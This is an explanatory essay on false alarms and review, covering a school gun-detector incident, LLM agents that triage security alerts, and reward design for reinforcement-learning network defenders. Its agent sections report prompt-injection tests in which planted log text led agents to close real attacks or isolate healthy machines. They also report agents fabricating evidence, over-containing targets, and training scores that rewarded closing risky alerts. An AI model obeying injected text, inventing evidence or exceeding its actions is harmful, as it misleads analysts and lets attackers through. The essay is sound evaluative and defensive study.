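Omnilert attributed the alert to the lighting on the bag and other image problems. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the student's hand, which held something at an angle near his hip or pocket that extended slightly beyond his fingers. According to the lawsuit, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. Such a rating usually measures how closely a picture matches the examples the software learned from. It doesn't reliably indicate the chance that a student is armed, because guns so rarely appear in front of school cameras. The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police.

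The lawsuit restates that finding as more than 99% false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. This slightly overstates the finding, because a realistic toy gun could set off a reasonable alert that needs no police. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. The district counts over 7,000 cameras and the inspector general 9,500, so the lawyer's figure would mean that each camera raises a false alarm about once every two years. Even at that low rate per camera, the safety department would face false alarms every day.

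The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software responds to objects and ignores race and gender. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather still believes that race played a part in both the alert and the principal's decision to report it. Software that ignores race can still make more errors with some groups than with others, so the inspector general's reasoning does not settle whether race affected the alert, and it has no bearing on the principal's decision.

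Reviewers corrected the detector's error at 7:06 by cancelling the alert. The failure to pass on that correction was a second error, and it turned a false alarm into an armed response. A false alert from a different detector could just as easily have led to the same failure. People, not software, took the final action. The principal chose to report the alert, the resource officer chose to call the precinct, and police officers drew their guns and handcuffed a student.

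Several of those people could have stopped the response. Ten of the alert's recipients worked for the police, and a police officer had helped to cancel it. The lawyer asks why none of them told the officers heading to the school that the alert had been canceled. The lawsuit also claims that those officers had the picture and did not examine it before they drew their guns. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

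Omnilert's spokesperson said the system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat, sending it for human review and ensuring "rapid, informed decision-making". The district's superintendent also said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to look at.

The claim holds for the first two steps, since the software flagged an object and people reviewed it quickly. That is weak evidence of quality, because a detector that flagged every umbrella would also send alerts for people to review. The claim fails on the third step. By the district's own account, the principal whose decision brought the police did not know that the alert had been canceled. Omnilert could say that its involvement had ended by then, but the principal learned of the alert through its messages and should have learned of the cancellation the same way. A system for deciding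 when armed police go to a school includes those messages and the people who read them, and that system did not work. After the students sued, Omnilert said that what happened to them "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

Omnilert also said it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That justifies a low threshold only if false alarms do little harm, such as taking up two minutes of three officials' time. A false alarm that brings armed officers to a group of teenagers could get someone killed. Such a sensitive detector is therefore justified only if cancelling an alarm reliably stops the response to it.

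### Why reviewers make mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's judgement too much weight, may explain why Omnilert's staff approved the picture within seconds, although the reason may instead have been a poor image. A similar check failed at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, which went into lockdown after software from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes employs analysts to confirm each detection before it alerts a school or the police. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company has published little about its accuracy or false-positive rate, so it is hard to know how often its analysts correct the software.

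Experiments can measure the bias directly because researchers control when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, falling from 82% to 46%. Mammograms are harder to judge than a photograph of a bag of crisps, so these percentages do not carry over to gun alarms or network alerts. But the experiment shows that trained professionals can follow a wrong suggestion more often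 than they correct it, even when they examine the evidence themselves.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many false or trivial alarms. Axelsson feared it but had no studies of security analysts to draw on. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The analysts reported that false alarms were very common and that they had to check them by hand. Many came from what the researchers call benign triggers, where the detection rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, as when an administrator runs a tool that attackers also use. To dismiss such an alarm, an analyst needs information about the organisation that is not in the alert. The study relied on analysts' own reports and did not measure how many attacks they missed.

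People can miss things just because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The reviewers in Baltimore County face a similar rate, since fewer than 1% of their alerts need the police. A reviewer who has cancelled hundreds of alerts in a row might also cancel the one that shows a real gun, turning a correct alarm into a false negative.

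At Kenwood, the reviewers responded promptly and the principal took the alarm too seriously, so fatigue does not explain what happened. The police may have been tired of the system. "AI is not the best," one officer told the students after the search, and another swore about Omnilert's alerts, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The officers drew their guns despite any doubts they already had, and even officers who expect a false alarm cannot safely act as if it is one.

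In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Even the two-minute review at Kenwood would have been far too slow. This is a reason to alert many people at once instead of waiting for a reviewer, but those people may then act on alarms that no one has checked. If Baltimore County had waited for its reviewers before sending the wider notices, the principal would never have received this one. But in a real attack, she would have had two minutes less to lock doors.

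Human review is also limited to the alarms that reach reviewers. The Antioch school used Omnilert too, but the gun was never visible to a camera running the detection software, so there was no alert to review.

The last weakness is that it was unclear who could cancel an alarm. The district's procedure gave that power to its safety department, but it also sent alarms about a possible gun to principals, who were only meant to be aware of them. A principal who believes there is a gun outside her school will feel she has to act. She must also be able to call the police if she sees a real one, so a cancellation must not forbid her to call. It can ensure that whoever takes the call knows reviewers have already cleared the alert. Training might have made the roles clearer. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but could not confirm this because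 the district supplied no attendance logs. According to UA.News, the Kenwood principal had received no training.

### How many alarms people can check

Reviewing twelve alarms a day at ten minutes each would take two hours, so the volume of work was not the problem in Baltimore County. Computer networks produce far more alarms. The earlier example of a million events, 100 of them malicious, gave about 1,100. If that many events arrive every day and an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, the daily work takes about 183 hours, or 23 eight-hour shifts, without allowing for breaks or bursts of alarms.

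An organisation with five analysts on duty has 40 hours, enough for 240 alarms. If the analysts pick alarms at random, they will examine about 22 of the 99 that reflect real attacks. They could look at everything by spending just over two minutes on each alarm, but then they may have no time to phone a server's owner or search for an approved change. Reducing false alarms helps far more than hiring does:

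| Legitimate events wrongly flagged | Alarms per day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,100 | 183 | 23 |
| 0.01% | about 200 | 33 | 4 |
| 0.001% | about 110 | 18 | 2 |

Even enough staff does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose that reviewers examine all 1,100 alarms, approve 95% of the true ones and reject 95% of the false ones. They approve about 94 containments of real attacks and 50 of legitimate activity, so precision rises from 9% to 65%. If automation bias leads them to reject only half the false alarms, they approve 500 wrong containments along with the same 94 right ones, and precision rises only to 16%. In both cases the organisation pays for 23 shifts, and the reviewers dismiss about five real attacks that the software had found.

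### When review still helps

Even the biased reviewers in this example prevent 500 wrong containments. Whether that is worth the staff and the delay depends on how much harm a wrong containment does, so review is most valuable for actions that are rare, disruptive and hard to undo. Deleting a system file from every computer in a company is one such action, and it can usually wait ten minutes for a reviewer. A laptop that is encrypting files has to be cut off immediately, but someone can reconnect it later. Automatic limits on what software may do can cover some of the cases that there are too few reviewers to check.

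Reviewers also need evidence that the detector did not have. If analysts see only the picture or log entry that the software misread, along with a high confidence rating, their agreement is weak confirmation. The Kenwood reviewers could check camera footage, according to UA.News, whereas Omnilert's staff had approved an image within seconds.

The people who can act on an alert then have to follow the reviewers' decision. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt these recommendations. It also told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials, and the police reminded resource officers of the procedure after school hours. Training and reminders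 only work if a frightened person remembers them months later. The app could do more if it clearly marks a cancelled alert on the same screen as the picture. According to the lawsuit, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. She would have seen a notice across the image while she was deciding what to do.

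## Language-model agents that judge security alerts

Some companies now sell agents that take over part of analysts' work checking alerts. These agents use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read log entries, write database queries and explain their conclusions. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 50 start-ups selling such agents. The agents can consider context that a fixed detection rule ignores, but this also gives them more ways to make mistakes.

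### From alert to verdict

In an invented case, an administrator's maintenance script starts on a management server at 2:10 a.m. on a Sunday. It signs in to 40 other servers with the administrator's account, restarts a service on each and deletes old log files. The administrator's manager had approved the work on Thursday. An intruder with a stolen password could leave similar traces by moving from server to server and deleting logs to hide the break-in. A detection rule for one account opening many sessions at night therefore raises an alert.

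The agent receives the alert as a short record containing the time, the rule, the account and the address of the management server. The language model has no direct view of the network, so it writes a request, such as a query for everything the account has done since midnight. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its next step. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a cycle of thought, action and observation.

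Here the agent might first hypothesise that someone has stolen the administrator's password. It searches for supporting evidence, such as failed sign-ins beforehand, a sign-in from an unfamiliar address or a large data transfer. It finds none, but finds the same 40 sign-ins on the first Sunday of each earlier month. Routine maintenance is now the better explanation, and the organisation's calendar of approved changes would show whether it is correct.

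Real investigations are often less direct. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent looking for the security identifier of a user's account. Nobody had told it how the database was organised, so it had to inspect the tables as it went. It found the user in the sign-in records, searched two sets of email records for a message, and used that message to find the identifier, although two queries would have been enough.

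The investigation ends with a verdict. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a system in which the model also gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and lists the log events it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closes the alert. Some agents can also start containment. Those in Barnes's test could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account.

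The agent should close the maintenance script's alert. If it isolates the management server instead, the job stops halfway and someone has to work out which of the 40 servers the script had reached. But if a real intruder had triggered the same alert and the agent had closed it, probably nobody would have looked at it again. An agent that closes alerts without approval is therefore acting autonomously, even if it cannot contain a threat.

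### Where a misreading can enter

An agent may not have access to the organisation's calendar of planned changes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note that some events remain ambiguous until information about the organisation shows whether anyone expected them. Their examples of such information are approved maintenance, account roles and change records, none of which their test agents could consult. Missing context can also make an agent miss attacks. When Canale removed the tables that link people to their devices and accounts, the share of attacks that one model passed to analysts fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease.

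A query may return only part of the data. Wu and colleagues cap the rows and characters that a query returns, because a long result could exceed the model's input limit. An agent that asks for an administrator's past activity and receives only the last two weeks could conclude that the account has never before performed the action that triggered the alert. A query with a misspelt server name might return nothing.

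Empty search results seem to make agents more likely to dismiss alerts. One agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested chose each search based on the results of the last. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, but 30.3% when at least one did. The agent apparently took an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, when it showed only that one search had found nothing. Part of this pattern may arise because some attacks are both harder to find records for and harder to judge. But only 3 of the 225 attack alerts exactly matched a legitimate log entry, so most could in principle be told apart from legitimate activity.

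Language models also invent evidence. The agent might report 12 failed sign-ins before the script started when the logs contain none. Jajodia and colleagues found that fabrication was among the three main causes of failure for o3-mini and two of the smaller Llama models, but not for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Software can catch this error if the model has to cite each event by its identifier. Canale imposed that rule and found that every cited event was in the evidence.

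Misattributed evidence is harder to catch because the event is real. The 12 failed sign-ins may belong to another administrator or a different night. When Canale's models examined real attacks, 56–68% of the events they cited were part of the attack. The rest came from other activity. Some of those events may have been useful background, but checking identifiers alone cannot show which.

An agent that decides early that the password was stolen can make almost any evidence fit. It can take the regular timing as a sign of an automated attack tool, and the lack of failed sign-ins as a sign that the intruder knew the password. Tsegai and colleagues give a similar example from their tests. One user's account had logged in to an email server seven times in three minutes, always from the same internal address. The agent concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack, because it judged the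 logins too close together for a person. An email program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same record.

Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate in two designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested. In the first, the agent criticised and revised its initial verdict, which corrected 16 errors but made 79 correct verdicts wrong. In the second, it wrote and answered a list of checking questions, which corrected 25 errors but made 132 correct verdicts wrong. The agent made most of the changes in the first design without seeing any new records, so it was mainly reinterpreting what it had already seen.

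### Text planted by an attacker

Logs contain text that outsiders wrote, so an attacker can plant instructions in them. The model receives both the logs and its operators' instructions as text, so it may mistake the attacker's instructions for the operators' instructions. This problem is known as prompt injection.

Canale found that crude instructions rarely worked when planted in fields that an attacker could write to. They led one model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close one extra attack, and led Gemini 4 to close no extra attacks. Plausible false explanations of the activity worked better. Canale had another model write them, see only the verdict and try again. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. With the false explanations, it closed 22% of the rest on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text. With the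 false explanations, it closed 17% of the rest on the first attempt and no more in the next three.

An agent told to treat everything in the logs as data can still be misled, because a false explanation is also data. An intruder who describes the 40 sign-ins as approved maintenance gives the agent the context it was missing. The agent can test that claim only against a record the intruder cannot edit, such as the change calendar.

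Barnes found a similar pattern in agents that could contain threats. Obvious attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded in at most 7% of cases, while planted text that fitted the security setting succeeded in 15–25%. An attempt counted as successful if the agent used a detail found only in the planted text, such as the name of a computer, in one of its actions. An attacker could use this method to make a defensive agent take a healthy machine offline.

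### What the benchmarks measured

ExCyTIn-Bench, which Wu and colleagues built with researchers at Microsoft, tests whether agents can investigate attacks. It asks 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, with the evidence spread over 57 tables of logs. A correct answer earns 1 point, and an answer that contains only an intermediate finding earns part of a point. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.293. The logs include legitimate activity as background, but every question concerns an attack, and none requires the agent to decide whether an alert is real.

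*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, gave models records of what malicious programs had done and asked 609 multiple-choice questions about them. The models answered 23–34% correctly, where a correct answer meant choosing every right option and no wrong one. On questions about reports of known threats, models that read the pages as images scored 43–53%. Because all the programs were malicious, the malware test does not measure how often a model would wrongly label a legitimate program as malicious.

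Two benchmarks from 2026 do include legitimate activity. For SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues assembled 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. Each came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent did not have to find the evidence. For ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues used 1,247 alerts, 225 from attacks and 1,022 from legitimate activity. The agent started with only the alert and had to search four days of logs. In the table, all the ALERT-BENCH agents use GPT-4.1, and their false positives are calculated from the published scores.

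| Test | Agent | Attacks missed (false negatives) | Legitimate alerts judged to be attacks (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench | GPT-5 | 3 of 55 (5%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| SIABench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 55 (2%) | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| SIABench | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 of 55 (7%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| SIABench | GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 55 (15%) | 34 of 80 (43%) |
| ALERT-BENCH | Single pass, up to three searches | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
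| ALERT-BENCH | Checking questions before the final verdict | 158 of 225 (70%) | 69 of 1,022 (7%) |
| ALERT-BENCH | AIDA, with separate investigator, critic and judge | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1%) |

GPT-5 judged all 80 false alerts correctly, but with so few cases, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3.7%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 37 legitimate users or programs for every 1,000 false alarms it examined.

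The much higher miss rates on ALERT-BENCH may come from the older model, the need to search for evidence, or both. In AIDA, the researchers' own design, a critic receives the investigator's conclusion and evidence but not the reasoning behind them, and a judge requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. This arrangement corrected the mistaken verdict about the email logins. AIDA did about as well with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it missed over 90% of attacks.

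ALERT-BENCH covers a narrow range of activity. All but five of its attack alerts came from noisy scans of a website, and AIDA missed four of the other five. The benchmark's alerts from legitimate activity were mostly successful email logins, encrypted connections and generic network warnings, so it offers little evidence about cases like the maintenance script.

Canale's simulation comes closer, because it includes nightly backups, routine engineering sessions and other legitimate work that resembles an attack. Before a language model was added, this work caused 16 false alarms a day. Flash-lite cut this to 2 and Gemini 4 to 2.7. But flash-lite also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. These results come from a single-author study of one simulated company over two days. Gemini 4 is much newer than GPT-4.1, so the attacks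 it dismissed are some evidence that better models have not removed the problem.

None of these results covers agents that can contain a threat as well as report it. Barnes ran four models through 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data while the agent investigated. The agent could take up to 15 steps per incident.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
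|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they found the real threat, but they often contained healthy targets too. Only 38–54% of their containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. Barnes calls the share of incidents with a wrong containment a "false positive rate", but every incident contained a real attack, so the figures don't show how often these models would isolate a server when the only unusual activity was a maintenance script.

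### A training score that favoured closing alerts

The failures so far are mostly misreadings, but training can also give an alert-judging agent the wrong objective. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts and then refined it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and a score rewards the better ones. The main part of the score was:

| | Alert was legitimate | Alert was an attack |
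|---|---|---|
| Close it | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to an analyst | 0 | +0.5 |

If *p* is the probability that the alert is an attack, closing it scores (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, and sending it to an analyst scores 0.5*p*. Closing has the higher average score when 1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4. The scoring therefore rewards the model for closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. Under this scoring, a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary review, a ratio that few security teams would choose.

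Before reinforcement learning, the small model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen in training. Afterwards, it closed 43–86% of them across six training runs. More training on the labelled examples, without the score, reduced the figure to 13%. Canale presents the incentive as a likely but unproven explanation, partly because a five-fold penalty for closing an attack gave mixed results.

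### Reading an accuracy claim

A vendor's accuracy figure can be true and still give a customer little idea of what the agent will do. An agent that dismissed everything would be 82% accurate on ALERT-BENCH and 99.99% accurate on a network where one event in 10,000 is malicious.

Precision can mislead in the same way. Barnes cites a published figure of 94% precision for language models that classify alerts in controlled settings. The single-pass agent in ALERT-BENCH had a precision of about 99% but missed 40% of the attacks. A buyer needs separate false-positive and false-negative rates, and the number and kind of cases used to measure them.

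Tests of these agents can include very few alerts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a prototype agent tested on six invented alerts, meaning that it caught every attack and flagged no legitimate alerts. A simpler set of rules caught 75% of the attacks in the same test, so there must have been four attacks and two legitimate alerts. An agent that wrongly flagged half of all legitimate alerts would have a one-in-four chance of judging both of those correctly.

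It also matters who ran the test. Jajodia and colleagues, at a Canadian university and Canada's defence research agency, tested models that other organisations had built. Tsegai and colleagues built both AIDA and the benchmark on which it did so well, and they adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded scenario. AIDA also caught 95% of attacks in a second scenario, which makes the result more convincing, but those logs came from the same family of datasets. None of these benchmarks tested a commercial product on a customer's network, where it may have better access to company records. The results therefore cannot confirm or refute a vendor's figure, but they give good reason to ask how the vendor obtained that figure.

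### Why agreement with analysts is a proxy

A security team can conveniently test an agent by comparing its verdicts on the team's alerts with the analysts' verdicts, which are already on file. But the team wants correct verdicts, and agreement with analysts is only a proxy for correctness.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and that an analyst catches six of them and closes the other alerts. An agent that closes all 1,000 catches no attacks but agrees with the analyst 99.4% of the time. An agent that judges every alert correctly has an agreement rate only 0.2 percentage points higher, at 99.6%, and the team would count its four extra catches as false positives.

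Legitimate alerts dominate a comparison of how often agent designs agree because they are numerous and often easy. On ALERT-BENCH, all five standard designs dismissed 879 of the 1,022 legitimate alerts. Agreement was lower on attacks, where it matters most, with only 32 of the 225 caught by all five.

The analysts' own records may also be wrong. An analyst may have closed an alert by mistake without anyone discovering it. Analysts who see the agent's verdict before deciding may follow it because of automation bias, in which case their agreement with the agent reflects its influence rather than its accuracy. Simulated attacks avoid these problems because the researchers know which events they caused, but a simulation may leave out the unusual but legitimate activity of a real company.

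### The case for these agents

The strongest reason to use such an agent is that many alerts might otherwise go unread. In the earlier example of about 1,100 alarms a day, five analysts could examine 240 and would find about 22 of the 99 real attacks if they chose at random. If AIDA's error rates on ALERT-BENCH held there, it would send the analysts about 96 real attacks and 12 false alarms, which they could check in 18 of their 40 hours. Even the single-pass agent, which misses 40% of attacks, would send them 59 real attacks.

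This comparison somewhat favors the agents, because it assumes that analysts choose alerts at random when they usually start with the most severe. A benchmark's error rates also may not carry over to another network. But the comparison shows why a high miss rate is not enough to reject an agent. The agent should be judged against the share of alerts that analysts actually cover, not against a team that has time to read everything.

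Agents are also faster and cheaper. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. At those rates, it could process 1,100 alerts one after another in about four hours for $120, while an analyst spending ten minutes on each would need 183 hours. An agent can also investigate the maintenance script at 2:10 a.m., when the administrator is asleep, and leave a record of its searches for an analyst to check in the morning.

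An unread alert and a wrongly closed one both let the attacker continue, but the closed alert looks as though someone has dealt with it. Analysts could use some of the time the agent saves them to examine a random sample of closed alerts, which would catch a few missed attacks and show how often the agent is wrong on their network.

Tsegai and colleagues recommend using AIDA to support analysts, not to make decisions for them. But in their test it closed 82% of alerts, and if nobody reads those alerts, the agent has made the decision. Canale's preferred system uses a fixed rule to limit which alerts the model can close. Alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated two-day periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded. With Gemini 4 judging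 the rest, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and no detected attack was lost. In three new periods, however, the model closed every alert for four attacks.

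## Network defenders trained on imperfect rewards

Canale used a training score to teach a model one decision, whether to close an alert. Other researchers also use reinforcement learning, but they train agents to defend a whole network and choose new actions throughout an attack. The agent acts in a simulated network and receives a number after each action, calculated by a rule called the reward function. It has no other information about what its operators want, so if the rule is wrong, the agent can learn the wrong behavior.

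### Learning in a simulated network

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2, or CAGE 2, a widely used training environment that began as a public competition. CAGE 2 simulates a small company network that supports a factory. The 13 machines fall into three groups: user computers, enterprise servers that support them, and an operational group whose server keeps the factory running.

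The attacker is a simple program that starts with full control of one user computer, and the defender can never remove it from that computer. To reach the factory's operational server, the attacker has to find another machine, break into it, gain administrator control and repeat the process deeper in the network. Once it controls that server, it can disrupt the factory's work, which the simulator records as an "impact".

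The defender takes one action in each time step. It can monitor the network, analyse a single machine, or place a decoy, which is a fake service that slows the attacker down. It can also remove an intruder who has broken into a machine but has not yet gained administrator control. Once the intruder has that control, only restoring the machine to an earlier clean state will work. Most actions need a target, so there are 145 possible actions in total.

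Suppose the attacker breaks into a second user computer. The defender sees the network as a string of 52 zeros and ones, four for each machine, and some of these change. If it removes the intruder at once, it loses no points. If it analyses another machine first, the attacker may gain administrator control, and the defender will then have to restore the computer. Each episode lasts 100 steps, after which the simulator resets everything. Over millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the defender so that it more often chooses actions that preceded high point totals. The resulting rule for choosing an action from what the defender can observe is called a policy.

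### One scale for a laptop and a server

A reward is a single number, so its designers have to express every kind of harm in the same unit. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, set out the CAGE 2 penalties in an appendix:

| Event | Points the defender loses |
|---|---|
| Intruder has administrator control of a user computer | 0.1 per step |
| Intruder has administrator control of an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per step |
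| Defender restores any machine | 1 |
| Intruder disrupts the operational server | 10 |

On this scale, one disruption of the factory carries the same penalty as ten restorations, or as letting the intruder control a laptop for 100 steps. The penalty for restoring the factory's server is the same as for restoring a laptop, although far more people may depend on the server. Other researchers have used the same penalties in their simulations, as in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025).

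A small change in one penalty can change which action is better. Suppose the intruder controls a laptop, and restoring it would keep the intruder out for five steps. The defender loses 1 point for restoring the laptop and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points for leaving it alone, so it should leave it alone. If the designers raise the laptop penalty from 0.1 to 0.3, the defender loses 1.5 points for leaving it alone and should restore it. Restoration is also better if the laptop penalty stays at 0.1 and the designers lower the restoration penalty to 0.3. For a server, the defender loses 5 points for leaving the intruder in place under the original penalties, so restoration is clearly better.

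This calculation ignores the laptop's role as a route to the factory. If leaving the intruder there adds a probability *q* of one disruption, the expected loss becomes 0.5 + 10*q*, and restoration is better whenever *q* exceeds 5%. An agent that learned well would defend the laptops, but the restoration penalty arrives immediately, while the disruption may come many steps later. Bates and colleagues suspect that the penalties give agents conflicting signals. In their tests, agents trained on these penalties restored enterprise machines and the operational server about 69 times per 100 steps, and user computers only 16 times.

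Another objection is that the reward penalizes the defender no more for an intruder on the operational server than for one on an enterprise server, even though the intruder on the operational server is one action away from stopping the factory. Adding penalties could correct this, but somebody would have to choose the size of each one.

### Five rewards compared

Bates and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested whether simpler rewards would produce better defenders. Their first simulator was Yawning Titan, which is much more abstract than CAGE 2. They arranged between 2 and 50 computers, or nodes, in a line. The attacker always entered at the same node, attacked in 90% of steps and never failed. In the main tests the defender could scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. They trained agents with five reward functions:

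| Reward | Points per step in Yawning Titan |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if every node is |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node |
| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised node, −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing |

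A sparse reward is zero in most situations, while a dense reward gives graded feedback at nearly every step. Designers usually prefer dense rewards because an untrained agent that almost never earns a reward has little to learn from.

For each reward, network size and order of play, the researchers trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Because the rewards use different scales, they compared the agents by the number of compromised nodes rather than by reward.

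The count depends on when it is taken. Suppose the attacker holds two nodes at the start of a step and seizes a third, and the defender then restores one. Two compromised nodes remain at the end of the step, and a standard simulator reports only those two. The researchers' ground-truth score also covers what happened within the step. If *m*_intra is the number of compromised nodes during the step and *m*_end the number at its end, then:

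ground-truth score = max(*m*_intra, *m*_end)

In this example the score is 3, and lower scores are better. The next table gives the average across all network sizes and three orders of play (attacker first, defender first, and random). It also shows the hardest setting, 50 nodes with a random order.

| Reward | Average score in all settings | Average score with 50 nodes, random order |
|---|---|---|
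| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 18.04 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 26.98 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 31.44 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 33.10 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward had about a third as many compromised nodes as agents trained with the complex dense reward. Their advantage was smaller when attacker and defender moved in random order, and they lost more than a third of the network. Random order was the hardest of the three settings and is also the most realistic, because real attackers do not take turns with defenders.

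The main tests used a standard learning algorithm called PPO. With a second algorithm, DQN, the two rewards that give points for a clean network again had the best overall averages. When the defender moved first, however, defenders trained with the dense negative reward averaged 0.77 compromised nodes, against 1.25 for those trained with the sparse positive-negative reward.

### Wrong rewards and poor learning

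The sparse negative reward is a clear case of a wrong objective. An agent loses a point only when every node is compromised, so it gets a perfect score even if it protects just one of the 50 nodes. When the attacker moved first, agents trained this way had an average reward of 0.0, the maximum, and an average of 9.3 compromised nodes. Further training could hardly help, because they had almost no points left to gain.

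The dense negative reward subtracts a point for each compromised node, which is very close to what the ground-truth score counts. An ideal agent would keep the network clean under either measure. But in the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, none of the 25 agents trained with this reward learned the best possible policy, while all 25 trained with the sparse positive reward did. The best possible score there is 0.90, because the attacker compromises a node in 90% of steps before the defender can respond.

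The action penalties also do not explain why the complex dense reward failed, because an agent loses 0.5 points for restoring a node but 1 point for leaving it compromised for even one step. The designers had described roughly the right goal, but the agents did not learn to achieve it. Better training could fix this, whereas an agent trained on the sparse negative reward needs a different reward.

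The reason agents learned less from more feedback is not fully clear. Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards can steer an agent towards worse solutions. To test the simplest alternative, that agents learn better from positive numbers than from negative ones, they changed the sparse positive reward from +1 and 0 to 0 and −1. They ruled this explanation out because the results barely changed when the order of play was fixed. They also point out that every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent rewarded for a clean network receives its reward early. In a task that begins far from its goal, an agent with a sparse reward might never earn it.

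### Testing the claim of lower risk

The second simulator was MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE 2. The sparse positive reward gave a point whenever no machine was compromised and the attacker remained among the user computers. The sparse negative reward subtracted a point for each disruption of the operational server. The complex dense reward used the usual CAGE 2 penalties. The attacker knew part of the network's layout and took the shortest route to the factory's server.

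| Measure in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | CAGE 2 penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Average of the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Administrator access gained on the operational server per episode | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Administrator access gained on enterprise machines per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
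| Restorations per episode | 66 | 75 | 86 |

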